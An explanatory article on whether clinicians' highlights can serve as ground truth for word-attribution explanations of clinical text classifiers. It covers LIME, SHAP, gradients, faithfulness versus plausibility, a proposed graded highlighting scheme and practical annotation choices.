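# Clinicians' highlights as ground truth for local explanations of clinical text classifiers

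## What is a local explanation, and why compare it with clinicians' highlights?

A text classifier is a computer model that reads a document and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or ordinary mail. Hospitals also have text to classify. After a patient goes home, for instance, coders read the discharge summary and attach standard codes for each diagnosis and procedure. The work is slow and prone to error. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) traces attempts to automate it back to at least the 1990s.

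A smaller task is enough to show the problem. Take a classifier that reads one clinical note and decides between two classes, pneumonia and not pneumonia. Here is an invented note:

> Ward 7B. 72-year-old man with fever and productive cough for three days. White cell count normal. Chest X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe. Started antibiotics for pneumonia.

("Consolidation" means that fluid or pus has filled part of the lung, which looks white on the X-ray.) Suppose the classifier returns a probability of 0.94 for pneumonia. The answer is right but comes without reasons, and inspecting the model's internal calculations does not help much, because a modern classifier turns every word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic to produce that one probability.

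A local explanation is an account of why a model gave its output for one particular document. The most common kind gives each word an attribution score, which is positive if the word pushed the output towards a given class and negative if it pushed the output away. Many methods score tokens, which may be parts of words. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of a negative film review that a classifier labelled positive. A reader can guess the cause of the error from the explanation, in which "funniest" and "hilarious" were important for the prediction and "disappointment" ranked high among the words against it.

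### Four ways to score a word

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners about the explanation methods they use. Eight named SHAP, seven named LIME and six named a gradient-based method. Attention weights are a fourth option and have long been used with clinical text.

LIME deletes words at random and records how the classifier's output changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For the pneumonia note, LIME makes perhaps a few thousand copies, each with a different set of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's probability from which words are present. The fit gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and the user caps the number of words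 in the formula. A word's coefficient is its attribution score, so if copies without "consolidation" tend to get lower probabilities, "consolidation" scores above zero. The result depends on how many copies LIME draws. Nguyen tested this on a simple classifier of film reviews by deleting words in the order LIME ranked them until the prediction flipped. This took deleting about 17% of the review on average when LIME drew 500 copies, and under 5% when it drew 5,000, which is close to what the best possible ranking would need.

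SHAP also works by removing words, but it borrows its accounting from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the players and the model's output as the payout. Imagine adding the words to an empty note one at a time and writing down how much each one moves the output when it arrives. The amount depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

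$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $S$ runs over all sets of words that leave out word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when the model has only the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word $i$. Suppose the model gives 0.1 with neither "consolidation" nor "pneumonia" present, 0.5 with "consolidation" alone, 0.7 with "pneumonia" alone and 0.9 with both. "Consolidation" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it scores 0.3. "Pneumonia" adds 0.6 or 0.4, so it scores 0.5. The two scores sum to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values guarantee this exact total together with two other reasonable properties. LIME with its usual settings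 does not guarantee all three. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because the 29 words of the note have more than 500 million subsets, so in practice SHAP software estimates the values from a sample.

Gradient-based methods need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of the numbers in a word's embedding changes slightly, and the simplest method treats words with large gradients as important. This can fail when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the output is due entirely to the input. A classifier that is already certain of pneumonia could be on a plateau like this. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients,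 starts from a neutral baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way. For text, the baseline is usually the embedding of a meaningless filler token, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding (*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, 2021).

Many neural networks compute an attention weight for each position in a document, then combine the positions in those proportions to classify it. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a user can read them as scores without further computation, but they cannot show that "White cell count normal" is evidence against pneumonia. Mullenbach and colleagues built a classifier of discharge summaries with a separate set of weights for each diagnosis code, and presented the four-word passage with the highest weight as the explanation.

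Researchers disagree about whether such weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradient scores on several tasks, two of which used discharge summaries from MIMIC, an open collection of intensive-care records. On those two tasks, the average rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction. These results came from a recurrent network; the weights and gradient scores agreed much better in a simpler kind of model. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that such findings do not completely rule out attention as an explanation and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one.

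### One note, several rankings

Local explanation methods can disagree even when each is calculated exactly. Suppose a classifier needs both "fever" and "consolidation", and its output equals the strength of the weaker signal. An absent word has strength 0. If "fever" has strength 1 and "consolidation" has strength 3, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to "fever", because "fever" has the smaller value at every point on the path up from zero, and only the smaller value affects the output. Shapley values give each word 0.5, because neither raises the output without the other. Deleting either word lowers the output to 0, so a method that deletes each word in turn gives each a score of 1.

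The first two results come from a clinical version of an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, who call the choice between them "somewhat subjective", and that seems right. The arithmetic is correct in all three results, and each is the correct answer to a slightly different question.

Explanation methods also disagree on real classifiers. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the top-20 word lists of five methods on one medical classifier in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*. The lists agreed well in clear-cut disease categories and much less where the diagnosis was uncertain. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often met such disagreements in their own work. Someone who runs two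 methods on the pneumonia note and gets two different lists needs a reason to prefer one of them.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers might compare a local explanation with clinicians' highlights to assess either its plausibility or its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In comparisons with human highlights, plausibility means more specifically how well the explanation matches what people regard as good evidence.

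In the pneumonia note, a faithful explanation could differ from what a physician would highlight. Suppose 7B is the respiratory ward, and nearly every note from 7B in the training data was a pneumonia case, so the classifier learned to rely mostly on "7B". An explanation that ranks "7B" first is faithful, though a physician would find it absurd. The physician would prefer one that ranks "consolidation" and "pneumonia" first, but it would misdescribe the model. That explanation is more dangerous, because it would hide that the classifier may fail as soon as the hospital rearranges its wards.

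Classifiers do learn such shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that distinguished messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The study by Mullenbach and colleagues includes the opposite case, explanations that are plausible to a physician but not at all faithful to the model. They showed a physician text snippets for 100 predicted codes and asked which ones adequately explained the code. The physician accepted 46 of the snippets picked by their model's attention weights, and 48 picked by a method that ignores the model and finds the passage most similar to the code's official description. They left out cases where this second method found no match, which helped it somewhat.

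Often nobody knows which case applies. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a model that predicted from discharge summaries whether a patient's hospital stay was long or short. Underscores, "no", "and" and "Your" were among the words that appeared most often in LIME's top-ten lists. LIME may have been picking up noise, or the model may have relied on the layout of the document. In the second case, those odd words were the most useful part of the explanation.

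### What ground truth would mean

Since the 2000s, researchers have asked people to mark the words that justify a label. These marks are called highlights or, more often in the literature, rationales. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) surveys the practice. It began with film reviews, as a training aid, because a model trained on highlights as well as labels can learn from fewer examples. Asking for highlights also made annotators label more carefully, and at most doubled the time they needed for tasks like sentiment or topic classification. Later, it also became common to use highlights as "gold rationales", an answer key for grading explanation methods.

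Calling clinicians' highlights "ground truth" gives them some of the authority of gold labels, and it is unclear how much of it they deserve. The man on Ward 7B either had pneumonia or did not. If the label in the data is wrong, a later scan or the course of his illness can expose the error. But physicians asked to highlight the important words in his note may choose differently. One highlights only "pneumonia", because it states the diagnosis. Another highlights "fever", "productive cough" and "consolidation", the findings that support the diagnosis. A third highlights all four. No further test on the patient would show which physician is right, and more than one of them may be.

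"Ground truth" might also mean the words that the model actually used. We can list these words for very simple models. Nguyen included a logistic regression, which has one fixed weight per word, so that the true contributions would be known. But nobody has such a list for deep networks, and clinicians cannot supply one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness.

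One reason to compare explanations with clinicians' highlights is that a clinician has to check a prediction against the note, and an explanation that points to the accepted evidence makes this quicker, provided it is also true to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats such practical benefit, or utility, as a third quality separate from the other two. Another reason, noted by Herrewijnen and colleagues, is that low agreement with human rationales can indicate that a model relies on accidental patterns, as the imaginary classifier did with "7B".

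The alternatives also have problems. Tests that delete words and measure how the output changes do aim at faithfulness, but they feed the model text unlike anything a clinician would write. Miok and colleagues made 500 damaged versions of a synthetic note, and the model still gave 86 of them, some close to gibberish, a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. A change in the output is hard to interpret when the input no longer resembles a clinical note.

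### Who makes the highlights

Crowd workers can annotate film reviews, but clinical notes need annotators who can understand them. Herrewijnen and colleagues list roughly forty datasets, and all three with a medical task relied on domain experts. Their time is scarce. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) had a clinical expert judge only 99 examples, with four explanations each, and trained a second classifier to imitate that expert's judgement.

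In practice the annotators are physicians, nurses or professional medical coders, and they read for different purposes. A physician wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and may care more about the X-ray than about the word "pneumonia", which only reports a colleague's conclusion. A nurse may give more weight to the fever and the cough, because someone at the bedside has to watch them. A coder needs to know which codes the record supports, so the stated diagnosis matters most. "Consolidation" alone would normally not be enough, even if it strongly suggests pneumonia.

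Coders have their own specialist knowledge. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, worked with a system that predicted codes more accurately than human coders, but concluded that using it still required a professional coder's expertise, given the state of the explanations. An explanation method that ranks "pneumonia" first and "consolidation" tenth could therefore match a coder's highlights well and a physician's poorly, on the same note and with the same model.

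## What do the three kinds of highlight mean?

The physician and the coder disagree partly because the highlighter has only one colour. "Pneumonia" and "consolidation" look equally important when both are marked, and "white cell count normal" usually goes unmarked because it counts against pneumonia.

A finer scheme gives the annotator three kinds of highlight. A strong indication makes the class much more likely but not certain. "Consolidation" is a strong indication of pneumonia, but a tumour or bleeding in the lung can look similar on an X-ray. A complete giveaway is enough by itself to determine the class. "Antibiotics for pneumonia" is one, because the treating physician has named the diagnosis. An opposite-class indication is evidence for the other class. "White cell count normal" is a mild one, since a bacterial infection usually raises the count. If the radiologist had written "no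 consolidation", that would be a stronger one, and the annotator would have to highlight both words, because "consolidation" alone indicates pneumonia.

No published study seems to report clinicians using exactly these three marks, so they are best treated as a proposed annotation scheme. The closest precedent is *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), for which two physicians and two electrical engineers highlighted 100 newsgroup posts about medicine and 100 about electronics. They had only one kind of mark and were told to highlight words without which a reader could not recognise the topic.

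It is hard to see which word in the pneumonia note would pass that test. The note still contains the diagnosis if "consolidation" is removed, and still describes a feverish, coughing man with an abnormal X-ray and a course of antibiotics if "pneumonia" is removed. Real medical reports are redundant in the same way. *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* describes a classifier that did about as well as usual when given only the five words that SHAP or LIME ranked highest in each report, and also when given everything except those five words. The three marks avoid this problem because the annotator judges how much a reader who had seen nothing else would learn from a phrase.

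### Highlights as likelihood ratios

"Much more likely" and "settles" are vague, but a likelihood ratio can make them more exact. It compares how often a phrase turns up in notes of the two classes:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{not pneumonia})}$$

The ratio tells a reader how far to change their mind on seeing the phrase:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{ratio}$$

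The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of the other class. Suppose 30% of the notes in a collection are pneumonia cases, and "consolidation" appears as a finding in 40% of the pneumonia notes and 5% of the others. The odds of pneumonia before reading a note are 30/70, or 0.43, and the ratio for "consolidation" is 40/5, or 8. Reading the word raises the odds to 30/70 × 8 = 3.43, which is a probability of 3.43 / 4.43, or 77%. The table gives the same calculation for one phrase of each kind. All the figures are invented.

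| Phrase | Pneumonia notes with it | Other notes with it | Ratio | Probability of pneumonia, from 30% | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "consolidation" | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% | strong indication |
| "antibiotics for pneumonia" | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 99.5% | complete giveaway |
| "no consolidation" | 6% | 30% | 0.2 | 8% | opposite-class indication |

A phrase that is equally common in both classes, such as "72-year-old man" might be, has a ratio of 1 and deserves no mark.

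An annotator would not calculate these ratios while reading. The ratios give the marks a meaning that two clinicians can argue about and that a researcher with enough labelled notes could check by counting.

No fixed ratio is high enough to establish a class in every collection. If only one note in 1,000 were a pneumonia case, a phrase with a ratio of 500 would raise the probability of pneumonia to just 33%. A phrase's ratio also depends on the other patients in the collection. On a respiratory ward, many of the patients without pneumonia have some other lung disease, and "consolidation" might appear in 20% of their notes instead of 5%. Its ratio would fall from 8 to 2, and a reader who started with a 30% probability of pneumonia would end at 46%. Annotators therefore need to know what the other class contains and roughly how common each class is, or they will grade phrases using different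 assumptions about the patients.

The logarithm of the ratio is even more like an attribution score, the number an explanation method produces. It is about 2.1 for "consolidation", 6.2 for "antibiotics for pneumonia", −1.6 for "no consolidation" and zero for a phrase that makes no difference. Attribution scores are also positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against. Naive Bayes, an old and simple classifier that treats words as independent, reaches its decision by adding up such logarithms. The resemblance is looser for a modern classifier, because its attribution scores describe the model rather than the notes that the likelihood ratio describes.

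Medicine's term for decisive evidence is a pathognomonic sign, which establishes a diagnosis by itself. The textbook example is Koplik's spots, tiny white spots inside the cheeks of people with measles. Hardly anyone without measles has them, so their likelihood ratio is very high.

A complete giveaway resembles a pathognomonic sign, except that it is found in the text rather than in the patient, so the conclusion it states may be wrong. Suppose the man on Ward 7B actually had a blood clot in his lung and nobody corrected the record. "Pneumonia" would be the wrong diagnosis but would still predict the label perfectly, because the coder who assigned the label read the same sentence. Annotators should know whether they are grading evidence about the patient or about the label. For most datasets of clinical notes, they have to grade evidence about the label, because that is what the classifier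 learned to predict.

### Giveaways and leaked labels

A plain highlight cannot separate decisive words from supporting ones, and lists of important words often mix them. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022) lists the words that one diagnosis model attended to most for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "Sepsis" itself is near the top, between the symptoms "hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "fever". If a clinician had highlighted all three words in one colour, an explanation that included only "sepsis" would earn the same credit as one that included only "fever". Kim and colleagues had coders grade extracted snippets as highly informative, informative or irrelevant, but even the top grade does not separate a stated diagnosis from very good evidence for one.

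*Extend and Explain* (Stremmel, Hill and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of what the two grades would contain. Its method repeatedly hides random ten-token passages of a document and records how much the model's probability for a diagnosis falls without each one. A clinical review of the passages with large effects found some that repeated the name of the diagnosis, some that used a synonym, and others that named a drug doctors give almost exclusively for one condition. Hiding a passage that contained "pneumonia" lowered the probability of pneumonia by 0.41. Hiding one with "NSTEMI", a type of heart attack, lowered the probability of that diagnosis by 0.42. The drop was 0.19 for a passage that mentioned amiodarone, a drug mostly used for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

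Under the three-mark scheme, "pneumonia" and "NSTEMI" would be giveaways and "amiodarone" would be a strong indication. The model's responses are in the desired order, but these are a few chosen examples from different documents, and the passages also contained other words.

Giveaway marks are useful for checking whether a classifier merely copies an answer that someone has already written down. *Improved Hierarchical Patient Classification with Language Model Pretraining over Clinical Notes* (2019) reports that, in sample discharge summaries, Integrated Gradients gave the highest scores to the words that followed the phrase "discharge diagnoses". The model ignored mentions of the same disease in phrases like "no family history", so it was not just matching keywords. A simpler model that only counted words could not make that distinction. But a classifier can find the right heading and copy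 what comes after it without learning anything about the disease.

Whether that is a fault depends on the job. A hospital that wants to code its old records needs software that finds stated diagnoses, and some tools do so by explicit rule. *A Comparison of Veterans with Problematic Opioid Use* describes one that searched 3.5 million clinical notes. It had a list of "absolute positive expressions", any one of which was enough to classify a passage as positive. In one passage the tool found "opioid dependence" with its diagnosis code, so it disregarded a mention of an allergy to an opioid painkiller, which would otherwise have counted as neutral. Each expression on the list is a complete giveaway, so the task is easy where one occurs, and high accuracy on those passages is not much of an achievement.

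The same behaviour is useless to a hospital that wants to predict pneumonia on the day of admission, because nobody has written the discharge diagnosis yet. The label has leaked into the input, meaning the classifier was trained or tested on text that was written only because someone already knew the diagnosis.

Deleting the names of diagnoses did little to solve this problem when Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tested it in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, using emergency admissions from the MIMIC records. They asked four language models to choose the right diagnosis from 50 groups, using different texts about the same 1,053 patients. The models were right 25.4% of the time with what the hospital had on record when the patient arrived, and 45.3% of the time with the patient's history as written in the discharge summary. Deleting diagnosis terms from every text lowered all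 the scores by a few points but left the gap at about 20 points.

A simple word-counting classifier gave a similar result. It correctly predicted the diagnosis from 55.9% of the discharge histories before the deletion and 55.8% after it. The words it relied on most included synonyms, abbreviations and descriptions of symptoms that no list of names would include. One was "melena" (black stools from digested blood), which pointed to bleeding in the gut. Replacing the names with a placeholder instead of deleting them made the placeholder itself a clue.

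Hindsight accounts for only part of the 20-point gap. Patients with cancer often know about it when they arrive, and patients with melena can describe it to the first nurse they meet. MIMIC doesn't record what patients said at the bedside, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

A clinician's grade is more useful here than a word list because a clinician would recognise "melena" as strong evidence of bleeding without needing the name of the diagnosis. But the grade doesn't show whether the text leaks the answer, which depends on when it was written. For a model that should predict on arrival, a diagnosis in a referral letter the patient brought along is a giveaway but not a leak. "Transferred for urgent endoscopy" may be only a strong indication, yet it leaks the answer if someone wrote it after the diagnosis. An annotation project meant to identify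 leakage would have to record both the grade and when the text was written.

Giveaway marks, unlike plain highlights, still let a researcher quickly compare the classifier's accuracy on test notes with and without a giveaway. If it gets 95% right on notes with a giveaway and 60% on the rest, it probably does little more than find the stated answer. The researcher can also compare the total attribution score inside the giveaways with the total for the rest of the note.

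One recent experiment suggests that large language models respond to more than the names of diagnoses. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), researchers picked the ten internal features that best identified each broad group of diseases, such as those of the circulatory system. All ten were active on full discharge notes because the researchers had chosen them that way. When Qwen models received only the name of a diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction", between 2.0 and 2.7 of the ten were active on average. On notes about a neighbouring group of diseases, the average was below one. So the features depend on the clinical narrative as well as the label. However, a bare label is a few words long and looks nothing like a note, and a full discharge note usually contains the diagnosis too. It would be more informative to run the same test on full notes after removing the words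 that give away the diagnosis.

### Evidence for the other class

Ordinary highlights also lack a direction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the best-known collection of them, brings together seven datasets. It defines a rationale as a snippet that supports the output, so its highlights leave out evidence against the output. Even a supporting highlight doesn't show which label it supports. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), three annotators judging how two statements relate highlighted exactly the same two words, "simile" and "metaphor", but chose three different labels.

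This matters when two explanation methods disagree about a sign. Suppose one method gives "White cell count normal" a score of −0.2 for pneumonia, and another gives it +0.2. If the phrase has no highlight, comparing the scores with plain highlights cannot show that the negative one is better. If a physician has marked the phrase as an opposite-class indication, the positive score is a mismatch and counts against the method that gave it.

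This is likely to be most useful for negation. *O2 supplementation disambiguation in clinical narratives to support retrospective COVID-19 studies* describes classifiers that decided from German clinical text whether a patient was receiving extra oxygen. LIME's top words for "no extra oxygen" were the German for "room air", "no", "not" and "without". For "extra oxygen" they included "with" and numbers of litres. These lists are sensible, but whether "no" is evidence depends on what it negates. A patient may have "no fever" while receiving four litres of oxygen a minute. A clinician would leave "no" unmarked in that sentence but mark it in "no oxygen", so a comparison with the highlights would show whether the explanation also distinguishes the two cases.

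A matching sign is weaker evidence if the model has learned to score a word the same way regardless of context. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) examined a clinical dataset of sentence pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Sentences in the contradiction class had a surplus of words that suggest normality and good health. A model trained on such data could learn to associate "normal" with contradiction, regardless of what is normal. A pneumonia classifier that had learned a similar association would give "normal" a negative score in "White cell count normal", in agreement with the physician, but also in "normal diet", where the physician marked nothing. Agreement on the sign is therefore stronger evidence when the unmarked words have scores near zero.

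Opposite-class evidence can also help explain an apparent error. Anaesthetists grade how ill a patient is before surgery, from I for healthy to V for someone who will die without the operation. *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* describes a case in which the model predicted grade I but the anaesthetist had chosen IV or V. The findings with negative Shapley values for the severe grades included injuries that the examination had ruled out and a perfect score on a scale of consciousness. The researchers concluded that the text did not suggest a severe illness. If a second clinician who did not know the label had marked the same findings as evidence against a severe grade, that would be good reason to suspect that the label was wrong or that the anaesthetist knew something that was not in the note.

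This is simplest with two classes, where evidence against pneumonia is also evidence for "not pneumonia". In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) asked people to guess the class of a text from the words that counted for and against a model's uncertain prediction. To keep the questions simple, they presented the words against the prediction as evidence for the other classes. This loses no information for product reviews, which were either positive or negative. But they also used abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics, where a word that counts against mathematics could favour computer science, physics or both.

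Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) faced a harder version of the problem in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*. Their models predicted several aspects of how much care a person needs from more than 72,000 German applications for benefits. When they combined the explanations, they discarded all negative scores as ambiguous, because a negative score for one aspect might mean a positive score for another. That was reasonable without marks to check the scores against, but it also discarded whatever the models had learned about independence and good health. With more than two classes, annotators would have to record which class each phrase favours, and the work would grow with the number of classes.

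### Where the marks are hard to apply

Physicians often name a diagnosis without committing to it. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) grades this uncertainty on a scale. At one end, the writer has ruled the condition out. In other cases, the writer favours it without asserting it, considers it only plausible, or says that nobody can decide yet. Applying the scale also requires finding the shortest quotation that signals the uncertainty, which may be a single question mark.

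Such phrases do not fit neatly into three marks. "Antibiotics for pneumonia" is a giveaway and "pneumonia ruled out" is an opposite-class indication. "Likely pneumonia" is presumably a strong indication. "Pneumonia?" might also be a strong indication in a discharge summary, where most questions have been answered, but nearly uninformative in an emergency department, where physicians write it about many patients who turn out to have something else. The borders between grades will always be partly arbitrary, and two clinicians with identical opinions about a phrase may grade it differently. It still seems better to collect the grades, because a researcher can merge strong indications and giveaways afterwards but cannot separate them if clinicians made only plain highlights.

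The scheme also has two grades for evidence for the class but only one for evidence against it. "Pneumonia ruled out" therefore gets the same mark as "White cell count normal", although the first could have a ratio of 0.002 and the second perhaps 0.7. This does little harm in notes that really belong to the pneumonia class, where "pneumonia ruled out" should be rare. In a note from the other class, "pneumonia ruled out" becomes the giveaway and "consolidation" becomes the opposite-class indication. Annotators therefore need to know which class they are marking for and, if the classifier got the note wrong, whether that means the correct class or the predicted one.

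A further difficulty is evidence that counts only in combination. The ratio for two findings together is

$$\text{ratio}(A, B) = \text{ratio}(A) \times \text{ratio}(B \text{ given } A)$$

where the last term is the ratio for $B$ among notes that already contain $A$. Say "fever" has a ratio of 2, and "productive cough" has a ratio of 3 whether or not the patient has a fever. Neither is strong, but together they reach 6, which is not far from "consolidation" at 8. An annotator who judges each phrase separately would mark neither of them. The reverse also happens. Once a reader has seen "pneumonia", the word "antibiotics" adds almost nothing, although it would have been useful on its own.

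Some words have meaning only in combination. One of the passages that Stremmel and colleagues examined contained "s", "p" and "cabg", which together mean that the patient has had a coronary bypass operation. An annotator can highlight those words as a single span, but can't do the same for a fever in the first line and an X-ray finding in the fifth. *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (2020) addresses this problem for machine explanations by presenting them as sets of medical concepts that tend to occur together in a class. Clinicians could similarly be allowed to link their highlights. For *DiReCT* (2024), nine physicians highlighted observations in clinical notes and wrote down why each one supported the diagnosis, and three senior experts checked the results. A written reason can partly serve as a link because it can mention another finding,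 but it takes much longer than highlighting.

Finally, annotators can highlight a statement that a finding is absent, but they cannot highlight the fact that a phrase is missing from the note. *CasiMedicos-Arg* (2024), a dataset of annotated medical arguments, counts "pancytopenia is not observed" (no general shortage of blood cells) as a piece of evidence, and lets annotators record whether each piece supports or attacks a conclusion. A missing phrase can also be evidence. In the invented collection above, "antibiotics for pneumonia" is missing from half of the pneumonia notes and 99.9% of the other notes. Its absence therefore has a ratio of about 0.5, and lowers the probability of pneumonia from 30% to 18%.

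That is a bigger shift than many visible words would cause, and a classifier can easily learn it. But a clinician can't highlight something that isn't in the note, and LIME and SHAP score only the words that are. The highlights and the explanation could therefore match perfectly while both leave out the main reason for the prediction.

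## How are highlights collected from clinicians?

To collect highlights, researchers choose notes, write instructions, train annotators and decide how to handle their disagreements. Each choice affects which words are marked, and so which explanation methods later score well against the highlights.

### Choosing the notes

Many conditions are too rare for a random sample to yield enough cases. In the charts that Stremmel and colleagues used to train one of their classifiers, the median condition appeared in 0.6% of charts, so a random sample would need more than 8,000 charts to include about 50 cases. Picking 50 notes with a diagnosis such as pneumonia and 50 without it is more practical. But annotators who notice that half of their notes have the diagnosis may start to treat weak phrases as decisive. The annotation guidelines should therefore include how common the diagnosis is where the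 classifier will be used.

Some projects annotate notes only from patients who have the condition being studied. For *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information*, South, Shen and colleagues (2009) had two physicians annotate 316 notes about 62 US veterans with inflammatory bowel disease (a group of chronic conditions that includes Crohn's disease). The physicians judged 98% of the phrases they marked to be relevant to the diagnosis, as expected when every patient has it. Such a collection shows what evidence for the disease looks like, but not whether the same phrases also appear in the notes of patients who only have a stomach bug.

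The number of highlights also depends on the type of note. About 31% of South and colleagues' notes were short addenda or came from services such as occupational therapy and the chaplain, and these contained only 4% of the marked phrases. Skipping them would have saved time, but the collection should include some if the classifier reads such notes, because an explanation that includes strong evidence from a chaplain's note is probably wrong.

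*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) is the main public collection of highlights for medical coding. Two pairs of professional coders were hired to highlight the evidence for billing codes in charts from MIMIC, each of which contains all the notes from one hospital stay. One pair coded for the hospital's bill and the other for the fees of physicians and other professionals, which are coded under different rules.

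| | Hospital coding | Professional-fee coding |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 302 | 52 |
| Highlights | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Codes per chart | 11.3 | 31.4 |
| Highlights per chart | 13.0 | 107.0 |
| Average length of a highlight, in tokens | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Highlights found in discharge summaries | 87% | 28% |
| Instruction | mark enough evidence | mark all the evidence |

Most classifiers of MIMIC records take only the discharge summary as input. This does little harm for hospital coding, but almost three quarters of the professional-fee highlights are in other notes, so explanations of these classifiers' output cannot match them.

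### What the annotator knows

Annotators can highlight a note with or without knowing its label. Withholding the label exposes wrong labels, but annotators who disagree with the label will highlight evidence for a different class. Annotators who know the label will always mark evidence for the intended class, but they may end up justifying the label, since a physician who is told that a note is a pneumonia case will probably find something to mark even if the note contains little evidence. Mohseni and Ragan, in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, told their physicians and engineers the topic of each newsgroup post, which is fairly harmless when the topic is medicine or electronics and anyone can tell which it is.

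In MDACE, the coders worked through each chart from scratch, but could look up the codes that the hospital had originally assigned and return to the chart if they had not accounted for some of them. In the hospital-coding charts, they confirmed only 45% of the original codes. One reason is that over 37% of the stays had no operative notes, so the coders could not find evidence for many procedures. Cheng and colleagues suspect that coding rules had also changed. If the coders had been told to highlight evidence for every original code, they might well have marked something for many of the unsupported ones, and nobody would have noticed that the charts did not support them.

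Annotators can also see the model's output before they highlight. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 99,125 highlights that cancer registries had gathered as a by-product of quality control. Software coded pathology reports, and specialists checked about 10% of those it had coded with enough confidence. When a specialist disagreed with the software's first choice, for example about where the cancer had started, they entered the correct answer and highlighted the evidence.

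This method produces a very large collection with little effort, but the collection isn't typical. It contains only reports on which a specialist thought a model's confident prediction was wrong, so their wording may be unusually confusing. The specialist had also just seen that prediction, and may have marked the words that refute it rather than those that best support the right answer.

Both projects let annotators report that they had found nothing. The specialists could leave a comment if the report lacked the relevant information, and MDACE's coders noted it in their coding reports. Without that option, annotators must either invent evidence or leave a blank that looks like an oversight.

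### Guidelines and practice rounds

The MDACE guidelines are short and tell coders to work as they would in real life. They also say that coders should not assign codes for symptoms if the chart contains a definitive diagnosis. A coder who followed this rule on the invented pneumonia note would highlight "pneumonia" but not "fever" or "productive cough". Most MDACE highlights are therefore probably complete giveaways in the three-mark scheme.

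Before the main batches, the two coders in each pair independently annotated the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.53 for hospital coding and 0.24 for professional-fee coding. The coders then reviewed each other's work, and a supervisor resolved any remaining disagreements. Alpha then rose to 0.97 and 0.96, respectively.

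The second pair of figures is the result of a negotiation, so it does not predict how similarly two coders would mark the next chart. The first pair is a better guide, although it comes from only three charts and one of the professional-fee coders was inexperienced. Some of the disagreement behind the low figures is also harmless. For one code, one coder marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a physician's note, and both were right.

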